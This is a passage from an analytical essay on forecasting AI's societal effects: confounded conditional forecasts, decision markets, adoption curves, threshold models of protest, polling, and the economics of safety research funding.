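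The result is still useful because it shows that most of these economists' disagreement would remain even if they knew exactly how capable AI will be in 2030. They disagree about how fast firms will adopt it, whether new jobs will replace old ones and how institutions will react.

### Why the gap is not the effect of faster progress

The table doesn't necessarily show that slowing AI down would lower catastrophe risk by 8 points and life expectancy by ten years, because the gap between the columns may not be a causal effect. Worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too, and forecasters should take those differences into account.

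In an invented example with only two scenarios, slow and rapid progress, regulation is equally likely to be lax or strict. The chance of rapid progress is 60% if regulation is lax and 20% if it is strict. The pace of progress does not itself affect the risk of catastrophe, which is 5% if regulation is lax and 1% if it is strict.

Rapid progress then has an overall probability of 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. In three quarters of the rapid worlds (30 of the 40 percentage points) regulation is lax. In the slow worlds it is lax only a third of the time. Therefore

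risk given rapid progress = ¾ × 5% + ¼ × 1% = 4%

risk given slow progress = ⅓ × 5% + ⅔ × 1% ≈ 2.3%.

Forecasters who understood this world perfectly would report 4% and 2.3%. But if a government changed only the speed of AI progress and left regulation alone, the risk would be 3% whether it sped AI up, do(rapid), or slowed it down, do(slow). Tightening lax regulation would cut the risk by four percentage points.

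The same error can also make rapid progress look safer than it is. Suppose that good safety research lowers the risk and also makes rapid progress more likely, because governments permit it. With the same probabilities, the forecast risk would be 2% in rapid worlds and 3.7% in slow ones. If rapid progress itself then added 2 points of risk, the forecasts would be 4% and 3.7%, so comparing them would show only 0.3 points of the added risk.

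Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote to their jobs estimate, where they write that the gap is not a cleanly identified causal effect. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise says its scenarios only partially identify the extra risk from rapid progress. The risk figures allow one rough check. If forecasters imagined rapid worlds as generally more reckless or warlike, their estimates of the risk from causes other than AI should be higher for those worlds. With rapid progress, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from *any* cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, they put the AI risk at 2% and attribute about 30% of the total risk to AI, which also leaves roughly 5% for other causes. But AI could be lowering some of those other risks, and combining medians like this is crude. The check also wouldn't show whether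 forecasters imagined laxer regulation of AI alone in rapid worlds.

A better survey would also ask about regulation. In the invented example, forecasters would give 5% for lax regulation and 1% for strict, whether progress is slow or rapid. Weighting those answers by how common each kind of regulation is overall gives the correct 3% for both slow and rapid progress. But every extra factor at least doubles the number of questions, and the surveys may already take a working day.

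Some regulation comes first and affects how fast AI progresses, so the calculation should remove its influence. Other regulation is a response to fast progress, so it is part of the effect. LEAP's forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected early accidents to trigger protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A survey that held all regulation fixed would leave out such responses, which the net effect depends on.

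Researchers can also ask forecasters about an action instead of a scenario. Karger and colleagues told people to estimate the effects of six economic policies, each in isolation, and to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt them. Economists expected subsidised retraining to raise labour force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point, and a universal basic income to lower it by two percentage points. The same wording could work for releasing an AI system. Conditions narrower than "rapid progress" also help a little, because they reduce how much the rest of the world can vary, though they don't eliminate that variation. In a Forecasting Research Institute study of AI and biological risk, the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that language models gained certain capabilities.

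The plain conditional forecast is the right one for some purposes. A city planning its emergency services can't control the pace of AI progress. If progress is rapid, the city should prepare for the higher risk, whatever the cause.

### Betting on each option

Prediction markets raise the same issue with money at stake. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and people read the price as the event's probability. In a *conditional* market, everyone gets a refund unless a stated condition is met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed *futarchy*, in which an organisation runs one such market for each option and picks the option with the best forecast. For example, an AI company could run one market on cyberattack losses if it releases a model and another on losses if it doesn't, then compare the forecasts.

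Suppose the company will release the model only if its private safety tests go well. Traders know that a release implies good test results, so they will expect low losses in the market for "release". The resulting low price does not show that releasing the model makes anyone safer. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* makes the same argument about Tesla's board. Firing Elon Musk may reveal that the board's chair wants to ruin him and will go on to hurt the company, so the share price conditional on a firing could be low even if a new chief executive would do a better job. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a similar problem with an American election, where a common cause affects both who wins and whether anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons.

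Letting the market make the decision doesn't automatically help. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price when the market closes, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other. If the truth about coin B comes out before then, someone who buys B for 90 cents either makes 10 cents or gets the money back. So traders should pay more for B than for A, even though A is slightly more likely to land heads.

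*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this as a real market. Traders bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted, until Bailey revealed the truth about B a day before the market closed. Dynomight also proved that no payout rule based on a trader's bid, the final price and the outcome can fix the problem when a low price cancels the bets.

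In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the result but not the conclusion. The distortion arises when new information comes out after traders set a price but before somebody decides. The prices in Bailey's market were right when it closed. Hanson proposes deciding immediately after measuring the price, and letting insiders trade so that the price already includes what they know. If the decision date is uncertain, the organisation can hold a fresh market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. Hanson also argues, in *Decision Selection Bias*, that the distortion is seldom large enough to rank the wrong option first.

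This could work for a company choosing its own release policy, if employees who have seen the safety tests trade on what they know or publish it. It would be much harder for AI progress as a whole, because no single decision sets the pace.

A more general solution is to make the decision partly at random. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises the theory. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision-maker simply follows the forecasts, no scoring rule can guarantee that they are honest. Oesterheld and Conitzer later found that in such cases only the forecast for the recommended option can be made reliable. This is a problem for estimating a net effect, which also requires a forecast for the rejected option.

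Chen and colleagues found a solution in 2014. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the forecaster's reward by that chance. If a company holds a model back with probability 5%, forecasts about holding it back count only when that happens, and they then earn 20 times the usual reward. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, forecasters have as much reason to be careful about that option as about the preferred one. They also gain nothing by steering the decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that the preferred option can still have a high probability, so the organisation usually gets its choice.

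*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a practical use of random selection, in which traders bet on whether scientific findings would hold up if someone repeated the study. The organisers can afford to repeat only a few studies, so they might give each one a 5% chance of being repeated and scale up the payouts to match. Repeating an unpromising study wastes some money, but releasing a dangerous AI system because of a one-in-twenty draw could do far more damage, and no responsible government would agree to it.

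Hanson therefore suggests randomising in one direction only, by rejecting about 5% of proposals that would otherwise pass. For AI, that would mean occasionally delaying a system that looked safe, which is much more acceptable. This would improve forecasts of what happens without the system, but Hanson concedes that forecasts of what happens with it could still be biased. A commenter added that the bets may need to be conditional on the *random* rejections. Otherwise, traders who don't yet know whether a proposal would pass will mix those with ordinary rejections, which happen for a reason.

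In a simulation, unlike in the real world, researchers can score forecasts for both options because they can run it twice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests AI models' conditional forecasts by changing a simulated world, for example by adding 500 gold, and comparing the forecasts with what happens in the altered run. In one pilot with Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, adding a meaningless condition to the questions barely changed its accuracy, but a real intervention made its forecasts much worse.

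## How populations adopt AI and react to it

In a survey by Karger and colleagues, economists disagreed mostly about what would happen once AI reached a given level of ability. People have to use AI before it can change growth or jobs, so a forecast of how society responds starts with adoption.

### The Bass model

Since 1969, marketing researchers have forecast the spread of new products with an equation by the American marketing scholar Frank Bass:

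dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted the product, and 1 − F is the share who haven't yet. dF/dt is the share who adopt per year. The constant p covers reasons to adopt that don't depend on other users, such as advertising and news. The term qF covers imitation, which gets stronger as more people have the product.

Suppose p is 0.02 and q is 1. At launch, eventual users join at 2% a year. Once a quarter of them have joined, the rate is (0.02 + 0.25) × 0.75, or about 20% a year, and at the halfway point it is 26%. When 90% have joined, it falls to 9% because few are left to join. Total adoption therefore follows an S-shaped curve.

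To turn F into a number of people, a forecaster also needs the ceiling, which is how many people will ever use the product. Early data say very little about it. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025. Each ceiling in this table, with its own p and q, fits both of those figures exactly:

| Assumed ceiling | p | q | Forecast for September 2026 | Forecast for September 2028 |
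|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.040 | 1.23 | 1.2 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 3 billion | 0.022 | 0.98 | 1.5 billion | 2.7 billion |
| 6 billion | 0.012 | 0.89 | 1.7 billion | 4.2 billion |

The reason becomes clear if we write the equation in terms of the number of users, N, and the ceiling, M:

dN/dt = pM + (q − p)N − (q/M)N²

The ceiling, M, can be estimated only from the last term, because in the first term a smaller p cancels out a larger M. The last term is tiny while N is a small fraction of M. If the ceiling were 3 billion, that term would have slowed ChatGPT's growth in November 2023 by about 2%, too little to detect.

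In September 2026 OpenAI reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users, as the lowest ceiling predicts. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has three unknowns and can fit most growing series of three figures perfectly. Small errors in the figures also change the estimated ceiling substantially. A figure of 1.3 billion would have implied a ceiling of 1.8 billion, and 1.1 billion would have implied 1.25 billion. OpenAI's total may include people who use its other products but not ChatGPT, and some of the slowdown may come from people switching to rival chatbots, which would lower ChatGPT's ceiling but not AI's. The model also holds the ceiling fixed, though it can rise as AI gets better or cheaper.

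Forecasters could instead estimate the ceiling from the work people do. Economists have scored occupations by their "exposure" to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could help with. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares such scores with a national survey of American workers and finds that the scores explain only about half of the variation in who uses generative AI. Some people use it for far more tasks than others who do similar work.

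### How much people will use it

In a count of AI users, someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week counts the same as someone who works with it all day. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) therefore asked about the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030 and gave a 75% chance of at least 9%. The median member of the public forecast 10%. The survey showed forecasters a current figure of 2%, which the researchers behind it later revised to about 4%. It's unclear what the experts would have forecast had they seen the higher figure, since 18% is nine times 2% but only about four times the revised figure.

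The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast that, overall, people would use AI in 10.1% of their work hours in 2030. Their forecasts were 8.0% if AI progress is slow and 24.2% if it is rapid, so they expect more capable systems to spread faster. For 2050 with rapid progress, they forecast 62%, while superforecasters forecast only 33%. In that scenario, superforecasters expect people to do two thirds of their work without AI, two decades after it has overtaken them at most tasks. The measure misses full automation, because a job that AI does alone involves no human work hours.

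There are now almost two years of data to compare with these forecasts. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that the share of assisted hours rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If the share keeps rising by 1.3 percentage points a year, it will be about 11% in mid-2030, close to what the economists and the public expect. If it instead keeps growing by 28% a year, it will be about 17%, close to what LEAP's experts forecast. The two paths will still be close in mid-2027, at 7.6% and 8.1%, so next year's survey probably won't show which group is right. LEAP's experts forecast 8% for 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a small prediction market.

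AI saves only part of the work time it assists with. Workers estimated that AI saved them 2.2% of their work time in mid-2026, up from 1.6%. If the ratio of saved to assisted hours stayed the same, AI assistance in 18% of work hours would save about 6% of work hours.

LEAP also asked about companionship, which covers emotional support, social interaction and simulated relationships. Experts expect the share of American adults who use AI for this every day to rise from 6% to 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040. The public expects 20% in 2040. A quarter of the experts expect more than 40%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The same report cites an Ipsos-Google poll in which 36% of Americans were not excited at all about AI companions, the largest share in any country polled. Even if the forecast is right, it is unclear whether this use would do more good than harm. Stanford HAI cites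 research in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, but also warns of emotional dependence, which is associated with psychological distress.

### Years or decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe that AI will take decades to transform society, as electricity did. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between the invention of methods, such as language models, the development of products that use them, and diffusion, which starts with early adopters and continues as people and organisations adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster progress in the laboratory need not mean faster effects outside it.

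Their main evidence concerns decisions in which mistakes can do serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A major reason is that nobody can fully test a complex model before using it. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

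The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that the two focus on the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it can install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can use ChatGPT with only a browser. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

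The two sides also disagree about what to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024 but that it assisted at most 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project answers that time spent using AI is a poor measure of its importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session.

Data from 2026 favour the AI Futures Project's predictions about how widely AI would spread. By May, 62% of Americans were using generative AI, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. People have also adopted AI ahead of their employers, as the AI Futures Project predicted. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026)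 reports that 52% of American workers told Gallup they use AI in their jobs. A Census Bureau survey analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that only 18% of American firms were using AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by workforce.

The evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor on depth of use. Of the 62% of adults who use AI, only about a quarter use it daily, or roughly 15% of all adults. Among firms that have adopted AI, 57% use it in three or fewer parts of the business. Bick and colleagues find that in 80% of occupations at least one in five workers uses AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do.

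The AI Futures Project also wrote that its adoption figures were "the lowest they will ever be". That has mostly held, but according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, one survey shows a fall in the use of generative AI at work, while two others show continued growth. Executives in most of the seven countries it covers expect their firms to use generative AI less over the next three years. The Bass model can't describe such a decline, because in it nobody ever stops using a product.

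None of this settles the group's main claim, that AI will speed up AI research. That claim depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, which employ too few people to affect the results of a national survey.

If individuals keep adopting AI faster than institutions do, harms that require only one user could come well before benefits that require whole organisations to change. For example, a criminal can use AI to help with a cyberattack without anyone's approval, but a hospital needs years of approvals to reorganise its care around AI. A forecast based on average adoption would miss this difference in timing.

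### Why average attitudes do not predict protest

People also react to AI in public, through protests, strikes, boycotts and votes. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of how such actions start. In the model, everyone has a *threshold*, the number of others who must take part before that person joins.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and those two rioters bring in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

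If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but the riot ends there because nobody else has a threshold of 1. The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51, but a reporter would describe the first as a violent mob and the second as peaceful citizens with one troublemaker.

A small difference can also decide the outcome when thresholds follow a bell curve instead of being evenly spaced. If the average is 25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12, the riot stalls at about four people. If the standard deviation is 13, practically everyone joins, because slightly more people have low thresholds, enough to keep the chain going.

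A poll showing that most people are worried about AI is therefore compatible with no protest or a very large one. The size of a protest depends on how many people would act almost alone, how many would follow them, and whether each group can see the other. A pollster could ask people how many colleagues would have to refuse to work with an AI system before they would refuse too. The answers might be unreliable, since few people have been in that position, and the example of the square shows that an error of one can change the outcome completely. A forecaster can more realistically estimate whether a population is near such a tipping point than predict whether or when it will tip.

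### What the polls show

Americans have become more worried about AI while using it more. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier. Pew's figure for 2021 was 37%. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share who have used a major AI tool has risen from 50% to 72% since about late 2024. It also found that people are much less comfortable with AI making decisions about them, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will spread slowly in high-stakes decisions.

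People may judge AI separately as users and as citizens. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. Someone can reasonably use a chatbot every day and still want the government to slow the technology down, because giving up the chatbot on their own would change nothing. Forecasters therefore can't safely infer consent from adoption figures, or predict from opposition in polls that people will stop using AI.

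Many Americans want AI development slowed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely to say "too quickly" (76%) than Republicans (54%), but about eight in ten adults, including large majorities in both parties, wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. The main finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

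It is less clear who would act on these views. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either party more than the other. Stanford HAI reports that only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 54% worldwide and 81% in Singapore. Opinions of AI also differ between countries, so American polls are a poor guide to the global response. Across the 30 countries surveyed in 2025, 59% of people said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks.

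Trends in these polls can reverse. Gallup found that American attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have got the direction wrong. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten Americans now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. In Pew's series, concern rose by only two points between 2025 and 2026, which is small enough to be sampling error. Forecasters who relied on only one of these series could therefore reach different conclusions about the same year, depending on which they chose.

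### Retraining, guaranteed jobs and basic income

Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, although the measured effects on employment are mixed so far. What they would want done about it matters for the collective response, and here they differ sharply from economists. Karger and colleagues also asked whether the United States should adopt the six policies whose effects people had estimated, with at most minor changes. These are the shares who said yes to three of them:

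| Policy | Economists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for two years for displaced workers | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Basic income: $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee: a federal job at $15 an hour or more for anyone who wants one | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Both groups like retraining. They are furthest apart on the job guarantee, even though economists expected it to raise labour force participation more than any other policy. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists must have had wider economic or social objections. The basic income came with a 15% tax on all goods and services, so some opponents may have been rejecting the tax.

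An analyst who asks economists what a sensible government would do may underestimate the demand for broad programmes. But demand doesn't guarantee a law, and the median economist gave a job guarantee and a basic income each less than a 1% chance of being in place by the end of 2026. Several respondents thought rapid AI progress would eventually make a basic income inevitable. The survey can't show whether the public would agree, because its questions about support didn't specify how fast AI would improve.

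### Polling people about AI that doesn't exist yet

Some people who worry about AGI argue that current attitudes are weak evidence of how the public will react to it. People answering polls today mostly have in mind chatbots that wait for instructions. A system that pursued its own goals for months and could do most jobs might strike them as a different kind of thing. Attitudes to COVID-19 changed within weeks in early 2020, partly because a few alarmed people persuaded others, who then persuaded more. Attitudes to AI could change in the same way after the first widely visible AGI, or after the first large wave of layoffs that people blame on AI.

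Even people who follow AI closely can change their minds quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they ask how reliable people's evidence can be if one product update changes their view of where AI is heading.

Current polls still have some value despite this argument, because some questions already concern much more powerful systems. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. But that answer commits respondents to nothing, and two thirds of the same sample opposed new data centres, which affect them now. If a third of the population acted on a belief that the risk of extinction was high, American politics would look very different. The argument also doesn't show which way opinion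 would move. AGI that made medical care and other services much cheaper could win over many people who now say they are worried.

Polls are most reliable for reactions to things people already know. A government can use them to predict that rules to keep humans in control would be popular with voters of both parties, and that a new data centre will probably meet local opposition. For reactions to AGI, pollsters could learn more by repeating questions immediately after real incidents and large layoffs, then measuring how far opinion moves and how long the change lasts. In the earlier calculation, deployment did more good than harm only if institutions had more than a 25% chance of reacting in time. Today's polls provide some evidence that the public would accept a strong reaction, but very little evidence about whether institutions would react soon enough.

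## How research funding responds

Research funding influences the net effect of an AI system because spending on capability research helps determine when the system arrives, and spending on safety research helps determine how dangerous it is by then. A forecast of society's response therefore needs to cover both budgets and how long each takes to have an effect.

### From money to safety

A simple response function links safety spending to results:

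g = g₀(R/R₀)^λ

R is yearly safety spending, and g is the rate of safety progress, meaning the proportional fall per year in the chance that deployment ends in catastrophe. R₀ and g₀ are today's values. If the exponent λ is below 1, each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.

With λ = 0.5, doubling R multiplies g by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so safety improves 41% faster. Doubling g would take four times the money. Nobody has measured λ for safety research, and the result depends heavily on it. Doubling R raises g by 15% if λ is 0.2 and by 74% if λ is 0.8. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes an exponent of 0.5 for how capability research responds to computing power. Gan also points out that some safety progress happens without dedicated resources. The more such progress there is, the less extra spending adds.

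In a hypothetical example, deploying a system today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, that risk falls by a tenth each year, and the system arrives in five years. The risk on arrival is then 11.8%. Doubling safety spending now lowers it to 9.3%, or to 10.3% if the money takes two years to produce results.

Now suppose that a boom doubles capability spending as well, and capability research also speeds up by 41%, so the system arrives after about three and a half years. If both budgets take effect immediately, the risk on arrival is 11.7%, almost the same as with no boom. If the safety spending takes two years to have an effect but the capability spending works immediately, the risk is 12.8%, which is higher than with no boom.

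The rate g also affects the best date to deploy. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an earlier launch.

### The latest totals

The table draws on *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which compiles companies' spending plans, and on Stanford HAI's AI Index. The figure for all federal research comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025). The two safety figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of donors, and from Almeida (2026).

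| Spending | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2026, planned | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Private investment in AI companies worldwide | 2025 | $344.7 billion | Stanford HAI |
| US federal research and development, all fields | Fiscal 2026, requested | $181.4 billion | Congressional Research Service |
| US public spending on AI grants and contracts | 2024 | $5.9 billion | Stanford HAI |
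| AI safety donations through Longview, an adviser to donors | First half of 2026 | About $177 million | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body | Fiscal 2026 | $10 million | Almeida |

These figures measure different things. Capital spending pays for buildings and chips that serve customers as well as researchers, and AI companies pass some of their investors' money on to the owners of data centres. No reliable total exists for safety research, partly because AI companies publish little about what they spend on it. All philanthropic safety funding in 2026 probably comes to less than $2 billion, and even $2 billion would be less than 0.3% of the four companies' capital spending.

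### How quickly each funder moves

Companies invest when they expect a profit, and they can revise their plans within months. In January the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion in 2026, and by July they had raised this to at least $720 billion. Construction takes longer, and in October Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity.

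Expectations of profit can also fall quickly. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that shares in Google's parent company fell almost 13% in a day in October, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Corporate investment in AI has fallen before. By Stanford HAI's broadest measure, which includes acquisitions, it dropped from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, and was still falling in the year after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. It reached $582 billion in 2025.

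Forecasters have underestimated this growth. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that LEAP's experts expected private AI investment to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030. The actual figure for 2025 was $344.7 billion. Stanford HAI's figure for 2024 is also higher, at about $151 billion, so the two series may differ. But investment in 2025 also exceeded double that amount, $303 billion, five years before the forecast date.

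LEAP covered the subject again in Wave 4, in late 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, while superforecasters expected 86. Experts also expected the value per employee of leading AI companies to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by 2030. Some respondents attributed high valuations and data centre construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without more staff.

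Experts in the same wave also forecast AI's performance on a set of hard programming problems, as a clue to how soon AI could speed up its own development. The median forecast was 33% for the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. If AI takes over more of the research, a given budget will buy more of it, so forecasts of spending alone will understate progress. The institute's summary of the wave includes no forecast of safety spending, and therefore no estimate of R for the response function.

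Governments often spend more on research after a shock or a rival's advance. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, had a budget of $40 million for fiscal 1958. Congress raised it to $134 million for fiscal 1959, which began nine months after the launch, and by 1968 it was nearly $500 million. Total federal research spending peaked at nearly 2% of GDP in about 1964, seven years after the launch. Sputnik doesn't account for all of this growth, because the foundation's budget had already risen from $16 million to $40 million between fiscal 1956 and 1957.

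ChatGPT had no comparable effect on public spending at first. Stanford HAI's totals imply that American public spending on AI grew by 64% in 2022 but by only about 20% a year in 2023 and 2024. In November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI that has been compared in ambition to the Manhattan Project. A race with a rival country gives a government reasons to fund AI capabilities, while a serious accident is more likely to lead to safety funding and new laws.

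Philanthropists may take years to change their minds, but they can then give money quickly. Coefficient Giving published its case for taking advanced AI seriously in 2016 and is more than doubling its safety donations this year. It decides on some grants within six weeks. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts much higher donations in 2026 than in 2025, but reports that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been involved for a long time, so AI's new prominence has brought in few new large donors so far.

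Researchers often need even longer, because changing fields may require retraining, and a doctorate takes several years. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which covers 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, finds that money and research attention tend to come years apart. If λ is low in the short run, a shortage of trained people is a likely reason. AI could shorten this delay, because a company whose models can do safety research can expand that research by assigning more chips to it.

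### What the money displaces

*Crowding out* happens when giving money or equipment, such as chips, to one kind of research takes it away from another. The displaced research would have happened in the baseline, so its value must be subtracted when calculating the net effect. If a government moves $1 billion from medical research that would have produced $3 billion in benefits to AI research that produces $4 billion, the net gain is $1 billion.

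American budgets show AI funding rising while other science loses money. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports a budget request that includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10% cut to nondefence research. Scientific American reports that lawmakers questioned the White House about nearly $1 billion in held-up National Science Foundation grants. This is weak evidence that AI funding is crowding out other research, because the government might have cut that research anyway. The budget request would also raise defence spending by $445 billion, about 370 times the amount for the supercomputers.

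Competition for computing power is more direct inside an AI company. Gan models a company that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Moving it from capability research delays them, which gives safety research more time but also prolongs the period of danger. In one scenario, using customers' computing power for safety research, with most of the effort early on, reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. The 75% is an assumption, so the size of the reduction is better treated as an illustration than as a forecast.

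It is better to take computing power from customers than from capability research if customers can immediately use what the research frees up when it ends, because any delay in ending it then harms them a lot. Capability research becomes the better source when it already takes more than 64% of the total. According to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the computing power should come from capability research.

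### How much safety is worth buying

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million value that American agencies typically place on saving one life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

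The right amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. Jones writes the remaining risk as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where x is the share of GDP spent each year, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and α is how effective the money is. In the main case δ₀ is 1% over ten years, money can remove half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Jones concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Over 10 million simulations with other values, the average recommendation is 8.1%. It is zero in a third of them, where the risk is small or hard to reduce.

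Spending 15.8% of GDP a year is inconsistent with the value of life that Jones uses. Ten years of such spending costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 at that value. The equation behind the 15.8% compares one year's lost consumption with the reduction in risk from ten years of spending. If all ten years of cost are included and the other assumptions stay the same, the best amount to spend is zero. It rises to about 3% of GDP a year if the welfare of one future generation is also included. Without future generations, it is about 8% if the initial risk is 5%, which is at the lower end of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites.

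It is easier to ask whether the next billion dollars is worth spending. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by three in ten million. Jones's main case implies a reduction of about one in ten million for the first billion, but that figure comes from a guess about the effect of spending a whole year's GDP. Early money has far more effect under the response function with λ = 0.5. In the invented example with a 20% risk, if R₀ is $2 billion, doubling it for one year lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points. Per dollar, that is more than 10,000 times the break-even rate, so the money would be well spent even if the example were a thousand times too optimistic.

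Other economic work also favours more spending. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, calculates that a society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid even the low extinction risks that AI optimists accept. That figure is the value of avoiding the risk, which research can't guarantee. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without giving special weight to future generations.

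Funders have done far less than any of these authors recommend. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones suggested spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, which is over 150 times the generous estimate of $2 billion for philanthropy. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, but disbanded the team responsible within a year. Jones blames the race between AI companies. A tax on AI chips could pay for safety research without relying on any one company to volunteer.

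### Do richer societies buy more safety?

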